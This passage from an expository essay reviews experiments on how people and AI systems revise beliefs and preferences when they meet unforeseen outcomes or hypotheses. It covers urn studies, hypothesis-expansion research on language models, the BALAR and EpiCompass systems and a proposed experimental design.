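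An ideal surprise would come without warning and immediately affect what people earn, but that might have counted as deception, so the experimenters ran two versions. They told one group that the urn held "two and only two prizes" and gave no hint of a second urn, but the first draw that could affect this group's pay came before the surprise. They warned the other group that new balls might be added, and its pay depended on the enlarged urn.

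In a 2023 presentation, Becker and colleagues reported how far the ratio between the two old prizes moved:

| Version and new prize | Participants | Size of the average change in the ratio | Participants who kept their ratio exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, 15 tokens | 75 | 0.007 | 23 |
| Unannounced, 375 tokens | 75 | 0.039 | 12 |
| Forewarned, 15 tokens | 93 | 0.016 | 23 |
| Forewarned, 375 tokens | 100 | 0.007 | 10 |

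The true ratio was about 0.67, so the averages barely moved. Participants' estimates for the old prizes fell by 8 to 14 percentage points on average, so they had not simply repeated their earlier answers. The rule describes the average participant well but most individuals only roughly. Just one participant in five kept the same ratio. In the last group, 61 of the 90 who changed it moved it in the same direction, which is too lopsided to be chance, though most of the changes were small.

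The experiment also used a case where nobody disputes the rule. No ball left the first urn, so anyone who understood what had happened had a good reason to keep the ratio, just as in the horse race, where learning of a third runner gives you no information about the other two. The experiment doesn't show what people do when a discovery favors one old possibility over another, as in the surprise party example.

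Almost no participants allowed for prizes they hadn't seen, though they could do so by giving the two old prizes probabilities that summed to less than 100%. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that summed to exactly 100%, including 182 of the 193 who knew that new balls might arrive. Afterwards, 44 people left some room for other prizes, up from 10. The forewarned participants asked for more money to sell a draw from the original urn, about 135 to 138 tokens compared with 110 in the other version. Becker and colleagues read this as hope outweighing fear, but add that asking for selling prices tends to produce higher valuations of uncertain prospects in any case.

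### Expecting more colors

In the second experiment, 174 people at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns containing two to four colors. After every draw they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles had each color they had seen, and how many had any other color. This last number, an explicit catch-all, fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of participants still expected another color after 30 draws.

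Becker and colleagues ran nine tests comparing ratios before and after a new color appeared, and found no significant shift after correcting for the number of tests. Individuals again varied. Of the 169 people who saw a third color in the second urn, 75 kept the ratio between the first two. Forty-six of those 75 left both estimates unchanged, perhaps because a button let them fill in their previous answers. But leaving both unchanged can also be the right response, since an agent with a catch-all such as "any other color" can take the new color's share entirely from it.

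On average, participants didn't do this. Their estimate for the new color plus whatever else might remain was larger than their old estimate for "any other color". Becker and colleagues class this as unpacking bias, a tendency to give an event more probability once it has been divided into parts. But some increase is reasonable, because drawing an unfamiliar color is evidence that such colors make up more of the urn. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the sampling formula from the discussion of suspected unknowns gives unseen colors a probability of 1/10 after nine draws. If the tenth draw is a new color, that color and the remaining unseen ones together get 2/11. The increase is a bias only if it is larger than the evidence justifies, and testing whether it is above zero can't establish that.

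### When the old world may be gone

A more basic worry about both experiments was that someone who isn't paying attention would keep the old ratio, just as a reverse Bayesian would. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up to separate the two. Each of 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the contents might change after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw. About half also knew that after any change the urn would hold five equally common colors. Someone in that half who became convinced that the contents had changed should give every color a probability of 20%, whatever ratios she held before.

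The published version, Becker and colleagues' *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that when such a change was possible, people eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one. So people can drop their ratios when they have reason to, and inattention alone probably doesn't explain the earlier stability. The result doesn't count against reverse Bayesianism, because a warning that the contents may change is ordinary information about the old possibilities.

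### Risk preferences after a surprise

The same theorems assume that a discovery does not change the ranking of old lotteries. In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) tested this assumption on 437 people in California. In the first phase, participants chose 16 times between a lottery with prizes from $0 to $21 and a sure payment that ranged from $9.00 to $16.50. The third phase offered the same 16 choices.

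In between, they faced a different lottery with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25. A control group saw all five prizes. Another group saw only the top three until a hidden one came up, when a message on the screen announced a surprise. The experimenters described every prize by how many times more likely it was than another, because probabilities for only three prizes would have summed to less than one and revealed that some were missing. Other groups either knew that some prizes were hidden or saw all the prizes but not all the odds.

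Ma and Schipper found no significant difference between any of these groups and the control group. The estimate for the surprised group is compatible with a shift of up to about $0.50 in the sure payment they considered as good as the lottery, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The data were also noisy. Only 263 of the 431 people in the main analysis chose consistently in the third phase, while the others switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payment as the payment rose. Ma and Schipper report that an earlier experiment by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people became more risk averse after choosing with incomplete information.

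Everyone in the study already understood the outcome, $8, and the new information was only about where the money might turn up. The experiment therefore couldn't reproduce the case of the holidaymaker, who divided a familiar outcome in two and valued the parts differently.

### When an AI system should expand its hypotheses

For AI systems, researchers have mostly tested whether adding hypotheses improves performance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, studied the decision to add them. Their learner sees positions from 1 to 16, each labeled 0 or 1, with 8% of the labels flipped at random. It assumes that the labels change from 0 to 1 at some threshold. A few 0s near position 16 could be noise or isolated exceptions, or the 1s could form an interval that ends before 16. The learner can accept a penalty to consider intervals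 too.

Let *p* be the probability that it needs the richer set of rules, Δ the loss per step from doing without them when they are needed, and δ the loss per step from using them when they are not. With *H* steps left and a price of *c*, expanding now is better than never expanding if

*H* × (*p* × Δ − (1 − *p*) × δ) > *c*

Suppose that Δ is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *c* is 4. (These numbers are invented.)

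| Steps left | Expand if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.33 |

The same evidence can therefore justify different decisions, depending on which position comes next. In one of their examples, expanding and recording an exception lead to different predictions for position 16. If position 16 comes next, the learner should wait to see its label before choosing between them. If position 2 comes next, every explanation predicts the same label, so waiting has no value and the learner should expand at once.

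Small neural networks that Li and colleagues trained on this task came close to the best possible policy, but language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. At the points where expanding was best, the language models' predictions of the next label had moved toward the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time, yet ten of the thirteen versions tested never expanded at those points. When the prompt stated how much expanding would gain per round, the choices of eleven versions changed with that number but not with the price or the number of rounds left.

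Reasoning before answering helped three models weigh the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions. But when the models had only the observations to reason from, just one finished reasoning, and it still didn't work out what expanding would gain. These models are small by current standards, so the finding may not carry over to the strongest systems.

The rule requires a value for *p*, which someone can calculate only if they have already thought of intervals, as the designers had here. The study is therefore a good model of deciding whether to include a known set of possibilities in one's reasoning, but not of discovering a set that nobody has described.

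### Systems that generate their own possibilities

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, come closer to such a discovery. BALAR is a program that directs a language model as it questions a user, for example a patient with headaches. The language model first lists some features that could settle the answer, such as how severe the headaches are and what triggers them. BALAR assigns probabilities to their values and asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It adds a feature when its questions look too weak for the rounds left. If it needs to remove 3 bits of uncertainty, and the best question removes 0.2 bits, then ten more rounds should remove at most about 2, so it expands. (At its default strictness, that is. A setting makes it quicker or slower to do so.)

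The new feature starts out independent of the old ones. Suppose BALAR gives mild headaches 0.6 and severe ones 0.4, and then adds a recent head injury with a probability of 0.2:

| | Recent injury | No recent injury |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Severe | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The total probability of mild headaches stays at 0.6, so BALAR follows reverse Bayesianism for refinements by construction. This is also a weakness, because if an injury makes severe headaches more likely, thinking of an injury should perhaps raise the probability of "severe", much as thinking of easy language raised the probability of a thriller in the cinema example. BALAR can't make this adjustment at the moment it expands.

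On 140 clinical cases, BALAR answered correctly 67.9% of the time with expansion and 58.6% without it, with a standard error of about 4 points on each figure. Turning off expansion also removed the new questions that come with a new feature, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the larger set of possibilities.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a system that helps AI research agents find hidden laws by experiment. EpiCompass keeps a tree of the hypotheses the agent has proposed, each with the evidence for and against it and a degree of belief. It records the unexplored part separately, as gaps in the explanations and directions worth exploring, and assigns these no probability.

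The beliefs sum to one over the hypotheses already in the tree. Someone who took them as betting odds would make the tenant's mistake of paying $1 for a bet on an incomplete list. They are better read as probabilities that assume the truth is already in the tree. But the agent assigns no probability to that assumption, so it can't apply a rule like Li and colleagues'. Instead, the language model judges which new hypothesis looks most promising. When a new hypothesis enters the tree, the model reassesses all the beliefs, and no rule requires it to keep their old ratios.

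The approach seems to work. With the same experimental budget, EpiCompass improved accuracy over the strongest competing method by up to 21.0% on enzyme reactions and 19.9% on altered physical laws, in relative terms. It also addresses a weakness that Yu and colleagues found in a simpler agent, where about a quarter of failures came from keeping a belief despite having recognized evidence against it. The accuracy scores measure whether the agent found the law, though, and it could do that without revising its beliefs coherently.

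### Whether language models' preferences fit a utility function

*Utility Engineering*, the 2025 study whose definition of coherence came up earlier, is the best-known attempt to measure language models' preferences. It had models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500 written descriptions, and swapped the order to correct for a tendency to pick the first. It then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation. The fit was better for more capable models. These models also had fewer cyclic preferences (under 1% for the largest), and the value they put on a lottery was closer to the average value of its outcomes.

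This is evidence against the view that language models' answers are mostly noise. It is weaker evidence for Completeness, because a model with a preferential gap might choose each option half the time, which looks like indifference when every choice is forced.

Suppose that the violinist picks the violin plus $10 over the plain violin 98% of the time, and the motorbike plus $10 over the plain motorbike just as often, so her choices contain little random variation. If she picks the violin over the motorbike half the time, a fitted utility function must give them equal average values, and it predicts that she will pick the violin plus $10 over the motorbike more than 90% of the time. If she has a gap, she will still pick the violin plus $10 only about half the time. A survey can detect the gap only if it includes slightly improved versions of both options.

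Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Li and colleagues found that models' decisions diverged from their own predictions, and that several models took costs into account only when they could reason before answering. A utility function fitted to quick answers may not describe the same model after it has reasoned for a few thousand words.

*Utility Engineering* also used a fixed list of outcomes. The experiments with people add outcomes partway through, and BALAR and EpiCompass add hypotheses. But none of these studies measures the same preferences in an AI system before and after introducing a new outcome.

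### A proposed test

The following design would do that for people or language models. It takes its repeated measurements and control group from Ma and Schipper, and its questions about beliefs from Becker and colleagues.

In the first round, participants choose between a week on the coast, a week in the mountains and staying at home, and between gambles over these with stated odds. The gambles reveal their utilities. They also bet on whether their train will arrive on time or late. Chance then assigns them to one of three groups:

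- The discovery group reads a sentence pointing out that the coast may be quiet or crowded, and another pointing out that the train may be canceled.
- The comparison group reads two sentences of the same length about things it has already considered.
- The informed group reads about crowds and cancellations before the first round.

In the second round, everyone answers the original questions again. The discovery and informed groups also value a quiet week and a crowded week, estimate how likely each is, and bet on a cancellation. A separate version could instead introduce a new action, such as a cycling tour few participants would choose, to see whether it reverses their ranking of the coast and the mountains.

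| Result in the second round | What it fits |
|---|---|
| On time and late keep their ratio, and the old outcomes keep their values | Reverse Bayesianism with fixed risk preferences |
| The coast changes in value, but the discovery group values quiet and crowded weeks as the informed group does | Finer outcomes |
| The discovery group values quiet or crowded weeks differently from the informed group | Changed values |
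| The discovery group reverses its choices no more often than the comparison group, and in no particular direction | Plain inconsistency |

More than one row may apply, since the same person can keep the ratio for the train and still divide the coast in two. The informed group shows how people value quiet and crowded weeks when they have known about crowds from the start.

If the ratio between a participant's probabilities for the train being on time and late changes when she considers cancellation, the experimenter needs to ask a follow-up question. Suppose she first gives on time 0.6 and late 0.4, and then gives cancellation 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratio, so the first two become 0.54 and 0.36. If she instead gives 0.45 for each, the experimenter can ask how likely a delay is if the train runs. If she now says 50%, the thought of cancellations has probably made the whole railway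 seem less reliable to her, which may be a good reason to break the ratio rule.

Individual ratios moved so much in the urn experiments that averages won't be enough. Each person should answer some questions twice in the first round, to show how much her answers vary when nothing has changed. The groups must also be fairly large. If 10% of the comparison group and 25% of the discovery group reverse their choice of holiday, the experiment needs about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

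Several things could mislead:

- Participants may take the sentence about crowds as a hint. The experimenters could say that they picked the sentence at random from a long list. But this tells people that there are things they haven't thought of, so all groups would have to hear it at the start, and the test would then apply only to agents that suspect they have missed something.
- An agent unsure of its first estimates may only seem to break the ratio rule, as in Schipper's example. Asking how confident people are would show whether the violations come mainly from those with doubts.
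- Forced choices would hide preferential gaps. Participants should be able to answer that they have no preference, and should then face a slightly improved version of each option.

Language models make part of this easier, because an experimenter can test identical copies. But a model was certainly trained on text about crowded beaches, so the sentence about crowds changes only what it attends to. An invented world with unfamiliar outcomes would be a stricter test, although any description of those outcomes also suggests how good or bad they are. A model that can see its first answers may also repeat them to stay consistent. If a fresh copy that can't see those answers chooses differently, it isn't contradicting any earlier choice of its own.

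None of these results would show whether an agent suffers needless losses, so the test should end with trades. Before the second round, the experimenter gives each participant a voucher for the coast. After the round, the experimenter offers to swap it for a mountain voucher for $1, and later offers to swap it back for another $1. Someone who has just thought of crowds has a good reason to make the first trade. If she also makes the second, with nothing new to consider in between, she ends up with her original voucher and $2 less.
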